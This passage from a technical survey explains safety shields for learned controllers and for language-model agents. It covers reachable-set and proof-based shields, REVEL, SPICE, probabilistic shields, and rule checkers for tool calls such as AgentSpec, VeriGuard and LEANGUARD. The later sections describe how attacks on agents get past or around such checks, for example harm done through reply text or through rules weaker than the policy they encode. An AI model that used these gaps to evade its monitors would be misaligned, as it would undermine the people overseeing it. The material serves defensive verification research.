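Their own shield, which uses no barrier function, starts with about ten linear controllers. A standard formula from control engineering produces each one, using slightly different settings. A *selector* chooses which controller to use for each block of 100 steps. The shield therefore switches according to the time, unlike the Duffing program, which switches according to where the system is.

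To verify a selector, the method calculates the *reachable set* for each step, which contains every state the system could be in after that step, given all possible starting states and disturbances. This takes fairly little computation for linear equations. If no reachable set overlaps the unsafe states, the selector is safe. During a run, the shield predicts the states that the network's action could lead to. If they are all in the verified set for that step or in the starting region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the linear controller acts.

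The controllers deliberately use the standard formula, which is designed only to keep the system stable, instead of imitating the network. Networks are often trained for goals besides safety, such as speed, and Xiong and Jagannathan found that linear copies of such networks often can't be verified.

This method verified a system with 896 variables in about 50 minutes on average. However, the system consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model with different offsets, and a system whose 896 variables all affect one another could be much harder to verify. The proofs also cover only 500 or 1,000 steps, unless a later reachable set happens to fit inside an earlier one, in which case the sets form an invariant. The method also needs linear equations. A designer can approximate a nonlinear system with them and treat the error as extra disturbance, but a larger disturbance makes the reachable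 sets larger and the proof harder.

### Shields from hand-written proofs

A person can also write the safe program and prove it safe with a theorem prover. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and the controller makes a new choice at least once every T seconds. The program specifies when each choice is allowed but not which one to make, so the same text describes both the safe controller and the shield.

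A suitable invariant is that the train always has room to stop. At speed v, its braking distance is v²/(2B). Before accelerating, it needs enough track to speed up for T seconds and then brake from the higher speed:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

A train travelling at 20 m/s with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 2 needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. If it accelerates first, it needs 40 + 1 + 220.5 = 261.5 metres. With 250 metres left, the shield would prevent a neural driver from accelerating, even though the train could still stop with 50 metres to spare if it braked immediately.

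The proof holds for any values of A, B and T that make physical sense, so a new train needs only new values. It also covers the movement between decisions, whereas the barrier conditions above are checked only once per step. But a person has to find the invariant, which follows from school physics for the train and would be harder to find for a walking robot. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether a language model can propose a barrier function and a controller together.

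Proved monitors like this one can also make the shield unnecessary. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a method that checks, before the network is used, whether its action would pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. If so, the network needs no runtime monitoring or fallback program. The difficulty is that the proof must now cover the network itself.

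### Shields from a grid

For systems too complicated for any of these proofs, a fine grid may still be the best option. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the state space into cells and solves the same kind of game as for the water tank. In one example, a player has to hit a bouncing ball often enough to keep it from coming to rest. With 1,300 intervals for speed, 550 for height and two modes, the grid has 1,430,000 cells.

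A table of that size wouldn't fit on many small chips. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. This reduces the ball's shield to 2,972 regions without changing which actions it allows. The final shield is a program of nested if-then tests, but it is too long to read comfortably.

The choice of variables matters even more than merging. A ball in flight gains speed as it loses height, so it crosses many cells, but its total energy stays the same. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy, 1,300 cells were enough. The tool built this shield in 5 seconds instead of 218, and merging reduced it to 79 regions. According to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), in extreme cases no grid works in the original variables, but a simple one works after a change of variables.

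Handling such general systems means giving up the proof that the shield is safe. The tool simulates each action from a few points in each cell (nine for the ball) to find out where it leads, and it could miss a dangerous state between them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields statistically. None of 10,000 shielded runs with the ball was unsafe, which puts the chance of failure below about 1 in 1,900 per run with 99 percent confidence. That may be enough for a ball game, but a machine that makes thousands of such runs a day would need much stronger evidence.

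## Can a shield protect a network while it is still learning?

A network that learns by trial and error makes many of its worst mistakes early, before it has learned which actions to avoid. In a simulator these mistakes only waste time, but a real robot could break itself or hurt someone. Zhu and colleagues' shield cannot prevent these early mistakes, because the synthesiser fits its program to a network that has already finished training.

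The designer can instead build a shield first and keep it on throughout training. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for problems with a finite list of states, and their shielded agents always performed at least as well as unshielded ones. Their shields forbid an action only if it could lead to a lost state, so they restrict the learner very little. In a continuous system, the invariant usually covers only part of the safe region, and the learner can't explore the rest.

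Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the shield's program brakes at 1 m/s². Like the train in the previous section, the car needs 200 metres to stop, so the shield takes over whenever the car would get closer than that at this speed. If the brakes are capable of 4 m/s², the car could stop in 50 metres. A network that braked later might earn more reward, but the shield takes over before the network can do this. More training doesn't remove this limit, because it comes from the program and its proof.

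### REVEL: a shield that improves during training

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, a method that keeps replacing the shield as the network learns. Its policy consists of a program g, an invariant φ that proves g safe, and a network f. As with Zhu and colleagues' shield, f acts unless its action could lead outside φ, in which case g takes over. A *worst-case model* supplies the states that an action could lead to, and it must include everything that can really happen. REVEL then repeats three steps, which together are a form of mirror descent, as in PROPEL:

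1. **Lift.** Train the network to copy g, so that it starts the round with the shield's behaviour.
2. **Update.** Improve f by gradient descent while g and φ stay fixed. The combined policy remains safe whatever f turns into, because the proof depends only on g and φ.
3. **Project.** Search for a new program that copies the combined policy and has its own proof. This program and its invariant replace g and φ.

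In the car example, the network might learn to brake at 2 m/s² as it nears the limit. If the projection turns this braking into a new program, the shield needs only 100 metres, and the network has more room in the next round. But REVEL picks the new program by how closely it copies the combined policy, regardless of the size of the invariant, so the room isn't guaranteed to grow every round.

The projection is the difficult step, because the copy must be provably safe. REVEL's programs divide the state space into regions with straight boundaries and use one linear formula in each. The projection splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each half, keeping the constants within a range that a verifier has proved safe. Suppose a constant is −12, and the verifier has proved values from −12.5 to −11.2 safe. If the next gradient step would move the constant to −10.9, the method stops at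 −11.2 and computes a new safe range around that value.

The verifier uses *abstract interpretation*. It tracks a box of states that is certain to contain every state the system could reach, so if the box never touches an unsafe state, the system can't either. REVEL never has to verify the network, which would have required a new proof after every update. The best tools of the time failed to verify even one of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

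The designer has to build the first shield by hand because it must exist before the network takes its first action. An untrained network has no useful behavior to copy, and gathering data to learn a shield would mean acting without one. The first shield can be slow, as long as it is safe. The designer also has to write the worst-case model. In their tests, Anderson and colleagues enclosed curved functions such as sines between straight lines because their verifier required linear pieces.

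They prove that over T rounds the average expected cost of the shields exceeds that of the best program by at most an amount of order

σ × √(1/T + ε) + β + L × ζ

The terms with σ, ε and β are the same as in PROPEL's bound. ζ is the probability that the shield takes over, and L measures how sharply the gradient of the cost can change. The extra term appears because REVEL computes the gradient as if the network had chosen every action. When the program acts instead, the network learns nothing useful from the result. Like PROPEL's proof, this one assumes a convex cost, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption.

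The experiments compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm that received a penalty for unsafe states, and CPO, an algorithm designed to keep violations rare. Each of these broke the safety rules on eight of the ten benchmarks. REVEL can't break them if its worst-case models are right, but it pays in computing time. The table gives the average number of violations per training run and the minutes REVEL spent on each part of its policy:

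| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network | REVEL: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 213 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 265 min |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |

The pendulum and cruise control benchmarks have simple safety rules, so their proofs are quick. On the other eight, the shield took 87 percent of the training time on average.

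REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten benchmarks. It did better on four than a version that kept its first shield throughout, and by a wide margin on noisy road and mountain car. In cruise control, where the task is to follow another car closely, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first. REVEL's car closed the gap sooner and still avoided a crash, while the DDPG and CPO cars drove into the car in front. On the other six benchmarks, updating the shield brought no clear gain, so a fixed one may be worth trying first.

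### SPICE: finding the nearest safe action

Often nobody can write down a worst-case model. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes SPICE, which learns a model from the data it collects. At each step, SPICE works out which actions would keep the system safe for the next few steps. It has no backup program or invariant.

SPICE computes a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For a program that returns x + 1, the weakest precondition for a result above 0 is x > −1. The condition x > 5 would also guarantee that result, but it would reject many inputs that work. In SPICE, the program is the learned model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

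Take a car with a speed limit of 1 that is travelling at 0.9. The model predicts that an acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, with an error of up to 0.01 either way. To keep the car within the limit for two steps even with the worst errors, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

which means that a₀ can be at most 0.9, and a₀ + a₁ at most 0.8. If the network proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE replaces it with the closest value that leaves a safe second action. For a car that can only coast or accelerate, that is 0.8. (A car that could also brake would be allowed 0.9, followed by −0.1.) The network's plan survives almost unchanged, whereas a backup program might have braked.

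SPICE doesn't have REVEL's worst-case guarantee, because its learned model can be wrong by more than its stated error. If that happens with probability at most δ per step, the system is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. With δ = 0.01 and five steps, this is about 95 percent. This bound applies only within SPICE's planning horizon, so a car could still enter a state where a later crash is unavoidable. The first policy, which acts at random to gather data for the first model, has no protection.

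On the ten benchmarks from the REVEL experiments, SPICE had on average 89 percent fewer violations than CPO, and 73 percent fewer than a similar system that used a neural network to predict which actions were safe. The 73 percent figure is a geometric mean of ratios, and two benchmarks account for most of the reduction. On mountain car, SPICE had 6 violations against 2,389 for the neural version, and on one obstacle course it had 2 against 124. Without those two benchmarks, the average reduction is only about 8 percent. SPICE had more violations than the neural version on three benchmarks, including 1,861 on a second obstacle course. Its returns were about the same as the neural version's and usually close to CPO's.

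### When some risk is unavoidable

If a robot's wheels can slip, almost every action has some chance of ending badly, and a shield that forbids all risk may leave the robot unable to move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed shields that calculate the probability of harm and block only the riskier actions. In Pac-Man and a study of service robots, learning with such a shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes than learning without one.

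These shields check each action separately, so small risks can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can picture as a robot crossing three stretches of ground. On each of the first two, the robot can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of a fall. The last stretch has a 10 percent chance of a fall and no detour. Including the last stretch, the total risk is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²) with one shortcut and 27.1 percent (1 − 0.9³) with two. If the designer accepts a total risk of 20 percent, the robot can take either shortcut but not both. To enforce that, the shield has to record whether the robot took the first one.

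Even a shield with memory can't always guarantee a risk limit while leaving every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a door that destroys it, and the designer accepts a 50 percent risk of destruction. A policy that picks the bad door in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that picks it in both is certain to destroy the robot. When the robot is in the left room and proposes the bad door, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in the right room. If it blocks the move, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the move, it has to block the bad door in the right room, which interferes with the policy that picks the bad door only there. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any accepted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no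 shield can do both.

A designer can still decide which risks to allow. One of their shields starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks which blocked choices would keep the worst-case total risk under the limit, and permits those in the next episode. They prove that updating after every step instead can let unsafe policies through. The main drawback is that the shield may need a very long list of past situations before it permits much.

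### Estimating the risks from data

Those calculations need exact probabilities, which designers rarely have. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each probability from recorded transitions and plan for the worst values in that range. Suppose a robot slipped in 50 of 1,000 recorded moves. The best estimate of the slip rate is 5 percent, but a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a 95 percent confidence range of about 0.7 to 9.3 percent. With 100,000 moves and the same slip rate, the range narrows to about 4.6 to 5.4 percent, so the shield can permit more actions. In the paper's experiments, shields built from single best estimates could violate the safety limit.

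Their shield also keeps a *violation budget*, the probability of failure that it can still allow. Before each action, the learner divides the budget among the states that might come next, and the expected budget after the action must not exceed the current one, even with the worst probabilities in the range. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the result about the two rooms because the learner gives the shield information that it would otherwise lack. With a budget of 50 percent, the learner has to declare before the coin toss whether to put all the risk on the left, all on the right or some on each.

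This shield needs data from a source such as a simulator or earlier runs, and it can't protect the system while someone collects them. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of states believed to be safe and rebuilds the shield as data come in. As with REVEL, the designer still has to supply a safe starting point. The paper's main guarantee covers a set chosen in advance and doesn't automatically extend to a shield that the system keeps revising with the same data.

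### Hiding unsafe actions from the learner

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a software library that adds shields to common training programs. Before training, it computes the risk of each action in each state, assuming that the safest possible actions follow. The user sets a threshold, and the library turns the stored risks into a *mask*, a list of yes-or-no values that specifies which actions the network may choose. With a threshold of 0.01, for example:

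| Action | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| Allowed | no | yes | yes | no |

If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky one. The library can also replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it. This works with any learning algorithm but can bias learning, because the network may get credit or blame for an action it didn't choose.

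In one test, an agent crossed slippery ground beside lava. With a shield set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. In a second test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

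The threshold limits the risk of each action but not of the whole run, the weakness that Heck and colleagues describe. If an agent takes a 1 percent risk at each of 100 steps, its total risk is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A threshold of zero, as in the test with the opponent, avoids this problem. The library also has to list every state, so it can handle only small problems.

### Programs, tables and trees

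Several of these shields are not programs that anyone could read:

| Shield | What decides at runtime |
|---|---|
| REVEL | a program of linear rules, and an invariant |
| SPICE | new inequalities at every step |
| TempestPy | a table of risks for each state and action |
| Heck and colleagues' growing shield | a list of permitted choices for each history |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield | a table of risk bounds, and a running budget |

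REVEL's shield is the closest to a readable program, although each projection can add regions. In TempestPy, the model is the readable part. For its grid worlds, the library writes the rules of movement as named formulas, but the table it computes from them doesn't include reasons for its entries.

The obvious remedy is to convert the table into a decision tree. This is harder for a shield than for an ordinary policy, because each leaf has to give a set of allowed actions instead of a single action. With four actions, a policy's tree needs at most four different leaf labels, while a shield's tree may need 15, one for each non-empty set. Neighbouring states are less likely to share a label, so the tree is larger.

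*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees instead of a large one to explain a shield's decisions. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a user asks why the shield won't let the vehicle keep its speed. The top tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, which makes some actions too risky. A second tree, built for that group of states, shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres. A third shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 and then hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

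These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they explain, but they only partly make the shields readable. The full shield still makes the decisions, and the system builds the second and third trees when someone asks about a particular case. A tree can also replace the table, as in the tool by Brorholt and colleagues, but their first tree for the bouncing ball was too long to read comfortably.

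## Can a language model write the shield?

Most of the shields described so far need a person to describe how the system behaves, as equations of motion or a table of probabilities. A language model that plays chess or handles a shop's refunds has no equations of motion, but its actions still need checking. In a recent chess competition between language models, 78 percent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses came from illegal moves.

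People usually write such checks by hand for each game. Lou and colleagues, whose code-only policies for text games were discussed earlier, mainly use their AutoHarness method to have the language model write its own checker.

### Writing a move checker

Gemini-2.5-Flash writes two Python functions. `is_legal_action()` takes the board and a move, and returns true or false. `propose_action()` takes the board and returns a move that should be legal. Lou and colleagues removed the list of available moves that some of the games print, so that the code couldn't copy it.

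During training, the code plays the game until it makes an illegal move or crashes. Suppose White has a rook on a1 and a pawn on a2, and `propose_action()` tries to move the rook to a4. The game rejects the move because a rook can't jump over a pawn. The next step depends on what `is_legal_action()` returned for that move:

- If it returned true, the checker overlooked the pawn too, so the model revises both functions.
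- If it returned false, the checker was right, so the model revises only `propose_action()`.

The model receives up to five failures at a time, with their error messages. The tree search described earlier uses Thompson sampling to choose which version of the code to revise next. Here it scores each version by the share of its moves that were legal. Training stops when that share reaches 100 percent or time runs out.

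This score doesn't penalise a checker for rejecting legal moves. If both functions leave out castling, the code can get a perfect score even though the finished checker will forbid castling. A shield that keeps both traffic lights red has the same fault in a more extreme form.

In real matches, the language model chooses the moves. If the checker rejects one, the model gets a warning and tries again.

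Training took an average of 14.5 revisions for the 32 games used in matches, and about 10 across all 145 games. Chess took 64. Lou and colleagues then tested each game's code in ten new runs of 1,000 steps, and every move was legal in all 145 games.

The checker also improved play. In 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker won 56.3 percent of matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, which won 38.2 percent. In 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.673 for Gemini-2.5-Flash alone. About two-thirds of the gain over Gemini-2.5-Flash alone came from Peg Jump and Rush Hour, the two games in which the unaided model broke the rules most often, so the checker probably helped by preventing illegal moves.

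### Why a perfect test score is not a proof

After ten thousand legal moves in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of illegal moves is below about 0.03 percent, but only if the moves in real play resemble those in the test. Apparently they don't, because in the one-player matches Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker still made illegal moves in 7 of the 16 games. In Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4 percent of its moves were illegal, more than a hundred times that limit.

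Lou and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the code chose the moves in the test, while the language model chose them in the matches, including some the code would never choose. A proved shield doesn't have this weakness. The proof for the pendulum holds for any push the network proposes, provided the equations are right.

Legality is also much easier to specify than safety. A game has complete rules, and every illegal move is flagged immediately without any harm done, so the model can learn from thousands of mistakes. An office assistant gets no comparable feedback when it emails a confidential file to the wrong person. The harm may be discovered weeks later or never. *Code as Agent Harness* lists verification under incomplete feedback among the field's open problems.

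### Rules for agents that use tools

An *agent* here is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that send an email, run code or transfer money. Each call is an action, so a shield can check it before it takes effect. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. This is one of their rules:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
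check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an attempt to transfer money. The condition is that the recipient is not a family member ("!" means "not"). The response is to ask the user before going ahead. The user's frequent payments to a son called Bob go through without a question, but a payment to a new colleague called Bob prompts one. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider.

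The rule is easy to read because the hard part is inside `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary Python function that a developer or a language model has to write. AgentSpec does not prove that this function is correct.

Wang and colleagues wrote their main set of rules by hand, based on descriptions of the dangers in their tests. With these rules, a simulated household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, such as fire and breakage. Without them, it completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 percent without the rules to 54.3 percent with them.

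They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and 96 percent of the risky household tasks that o1 hadn't seen. The paper also calls the 96 percent figure "precision", which would mean the share of stopped tasks that were risky, so it is unclear how often the rules stopped harmless tasks.

### Adding a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write both the check and a formal statement of what the check must do. Suppose a company wants its agent to email only company addresses. The model writes a Python function that takes a list of recipients and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes conditions for the function, such as "if any recipient is outside the company, the result is deny". The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and tests the function on examples. A program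 verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code, much as in CEGIS.

The proof covers only the function. At runtime, another call to a language model extracts the list of recipients from the agent's text. If it misses one, the function returns the correct result for an incomplete list.

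Without a defence, simulated attacks had average success rates of 49.9 to 63.7 percent across four language models, and VeriGuard reduced the rate to zero for all four. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their real tasks with VeriGuard, 63 percent compared with 40 percent when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attacks' success rate reached zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark can't show how much the proof helps.

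In VeriGuard, each new function needs its own proof. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the component that applies the rules always follows their logical meaning. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A language model drafts the rules from a written policy, and people correct them. The rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a shop's agent may exchange an item only once, and only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The checker looks for the confirmation in trusted records, so the agent can't pass the check by claiming that the customer agreed.

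In simulated customer service, agents without this checker made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, while agents with it made none. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the checker and 70.9 percent when it identified the rule they had broken, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A shield for a pendulum can supply a safe action as well as block a bad one. Sankar and colleagues similarly searched for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. They found a provably acceptable change for 88 of 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value. They ran this search only on recorded calls, so no agent has used these corrections yet.

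In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, and rely on simple automatic checks of the rules instead of a proof. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, an existing rule language. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model only proposes rules, a logical solver looks for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator reviews the result.

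### What the checks block

Few of these papers count blocked harmless actions directly. Most instead report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. In this table, "harm" is the share of attacks that succeeded or, for the robot, the share of hazardous tasks completed. Each cell gives the rate without the checks, then the rate with them.

| Checks | Test | Harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
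|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, hand-written rules | household robot | 0–79%, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% |
| Miculicich and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | agents in ten fields | 51.9%, then 0% | 42.1%, then 63.3% (under attack) |
| Yu and colleagues | banking assistant | 46.5%, then 0% | 79.2%, then 70.8% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only rules | seven applications | 57.9%, then 5.9% | 53.1%, then 12.5% |

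The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In the second row, the checks raise the number of completed tasks because successful attacks often prevent the agent from finishing its work.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the rules. The rules in this test let the agents read data but not change it, so the agents failed most tasks that required a change. In the telecom part, where ordinary tasks rarely require one, the agents completed as many tasks as before, and the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

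A check on tool calls also can't stop an agent from causing harm through what it writes. In the medical part of the test, some attacks meant to make the agent give a wrong diagnosis or ignore allergies still succeeded, because the agent could do the harm in its reply without making a forbidden call.

### Enforcing the wrong rule exactly

A shield applies a rule as written, whereas a person will often work out what a badly worded rule was meant to say. Yu and colleagues give the example of a shop whose policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools for looking customers up, which the agent needed to authenticate them, so the agent could never have helped anyone.

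Simple checks can find this kind of mistake. The NOMOS compiler finds the tools that can satisfy each rule's condition and removes them from the list of tools the rule blocks. It also looks for rules that depend on information a tool doesn't receive. These and similar checks found faults in 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop. With the corrected rules, the share of the airline agent's data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent.

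A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A phone company's policy says that the agent must make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the opposite of the policy. A proof that the code follows this rule would have succeeded.

Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rules to recorded conversations from an agent without a shield. In the conversations that ended well, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The model had also applied the same condition to a tool that restores a suspended phone line. There it would have refused none of 44 tool calls, so that part of the rule could stay.

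Replaying successful conversations can show that a rule is too strict, but it won't expose a rule that is too weak, because such a rule blocks none of them. In a test with a travel assistant, one attack added a calendar entry because the rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. The rules that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues had both kinds of error. One was meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids but banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another was meant to keep a self-driving car below 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied only in the fast lane.

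Someone therefore has to compare the formal rules with what the policy was meant to achieve. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes the specification, the checker and a proof that the two agree, but a person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy. Miculicich and colleagues likewise say that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on the user checking the generated conditions. When no user is available to answer questions, VeriGuard chooses the most plausible reading of the request, and the proof applies to that reading.

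## What can be proved about a program, and at what cost?

VeriGuard's proofs cover small functions that check an agent's actions. When the program is itself the controller, people usually want to know what will happen after it acts, and they can't work that out from its code alone. A thermostat's code shows that the heater comes on below 19 degrees, but whether the room ever cools to 10 also depends on the heater's power and the weather.

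| Property | Example for a car | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on outputs | the steering command never exceeds a limit | the program |
| Smoothness | nearly steady readings never cause a jerk | the program |
| Robustness | a small sensor error doesn't change the action | the program and a state to test |
| Stability | the car returns to the centre line after a bump | the program and a model of the car |
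| Safety for a limited time | the car stays on the road for ten seconds | the same, and the possible starting states |
| Safety for unlimited time | the car never leaves the road | the same, and an invariant |

### Proofs from the program's text

Verma and colleagues proved output bounds for their racing programs. If the engine speed stays between 0 and 1 and the position between −1 and 1, the accelerator command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering command stays below 101.08 in size. The steering program for Aalborg is

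```
steering = -0.97  * position
           - 0.05  * (sum of the last five positions)
           + 49.98 * (previous position - position)
```

Its largest command comes when the car jumps from position 1 to −1 between two readings, with the three earlier readings at −1:

0.97 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 + 49.98 × 2 = 101.08

The proof includes no model of the car, so it has to allow for the car crossing the whole track in one time step, which no car can do. Verma and colleagues remark that these bounds are not very useful in their simulator, which clips every command to a fixed range anyway, but could be critical elsewhere.

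They also proved a smoothness property. If six successive changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This is consistent with the published constants, which allow a change of about 0.48, a third of it from the program switching targets near the centre line.

The matching claim for steering is that the command changes by less than 0.11 when the position is equally steady. The published steering programs don't seem to meet this limit. If the car has held one position and then shifts by 0.005, the last term of the Aalborg program alone changes the command by 49.98 × 0.005 = 0.25. The program is short enough for a reader to find this mismatch with a calculator. The paper may misprint either the limit or the constants.

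Bastani and colleagues checked robustness, which they define as how far all the inputs can be off before the policy might choose a different action. A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, so a state's robustness is its distance to the nearest box with a different action. For their 769-node Atari Pong tree, computing this distance took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

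For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same game and checked it with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its answers were also less precise. A program can also be slow to check. The 7,967-node tree produced by DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

### How a solver checks a two-branch controller

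Many of these proofs use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a tool that looks for values that satisfy logical and numerical conditions. To prove a property, the verifier uses the solver to search for a case that breaks it. If no such case exists, the property holds.

Suppose a tank loses 1 litre per step and must stay between 2 and 8 litres. Its controller is

```
if level < 5 then inflow = 4 - 0.5 * level
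else inflow = 0
```

With w for the current level and w′ for the next, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of these:

- 2 ≤ w ≤ 8
- either w < 5 and w′ = 0.5w + 3, or w ≥ 5 and w′ = w − 1
- either w′ < 2 or w′ > 8

The two branches and the two ways to fail give four cases:

| Branch | Failure | This would need | But in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| w < 5 | w′ < 2 | w < −2 | w ≥ 2 |
| w < 5 | w′ > 8 | w > 10 | w < 5 |
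| w ≥ 5 | w′ < 2 | w < 3 | w ≥ 5 |
| w ≥ 5 | w′ > 8 | w > 9 | w ≤ 8 |

All four are impossible, so a level in the safe range always leads to another safe level. The range is therefore an invariant, and the tank stays safe indefinitely. If the designer had typed 7 instead of 4, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as w = 4.5, which leads to 8.25 litres.

When the safe range isn't an invariant, the verifier may have to follow the system over many steps, and the number of cases grows quickly. A program with two branches has 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps and about a trillion over 40. Solvers don't have to check each one, because when they find a contradictory combination of branches, they skip every longer sequence that contains that combination. This often works well, but it isn't guaranteed to for a new program.

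Loops make verification harder. The verifier can write out every pass of a loop that runs a fixed number of times, such as the one that sums five readings in the racing programs. If the number of passes depends on the data, the loop needs its own invariant. Nonlinear terms make each case harder to check. Solvers handle linear conditions efficiently, but exact methods for products of variables become much slower as variables are added, and no algorithm can settle every question that involves sines. Verifiers therefore often approximate the nonlinear terms, as in the shield proofs.

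### A flaw in a perfect Pong player

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their decision tree for Atari Pong never loses, because they had no equations for the game. They wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player's paddle guards the bottom of the screen. They trained a 600-neuron network to play it, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from the network. Both had perfect scores over 50 test games.

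The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step. It is therefore enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same proof applies again after each return, so the player never loses.

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. From this case, Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and they added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. In a separate repair, they lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved both repaired versions correct, and every check took less than five seconds.

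The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to know whether it failed on others. They also had no clear way to repair it so precisely, since changing a network's weights usually changes its actions in many states.

The cart-pole results are more limited. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree with a single test keeps the pole above a certain height. But the proof covers only the first ten steps from nearly upright starting positions, and it uses a linear approximation of the motion.

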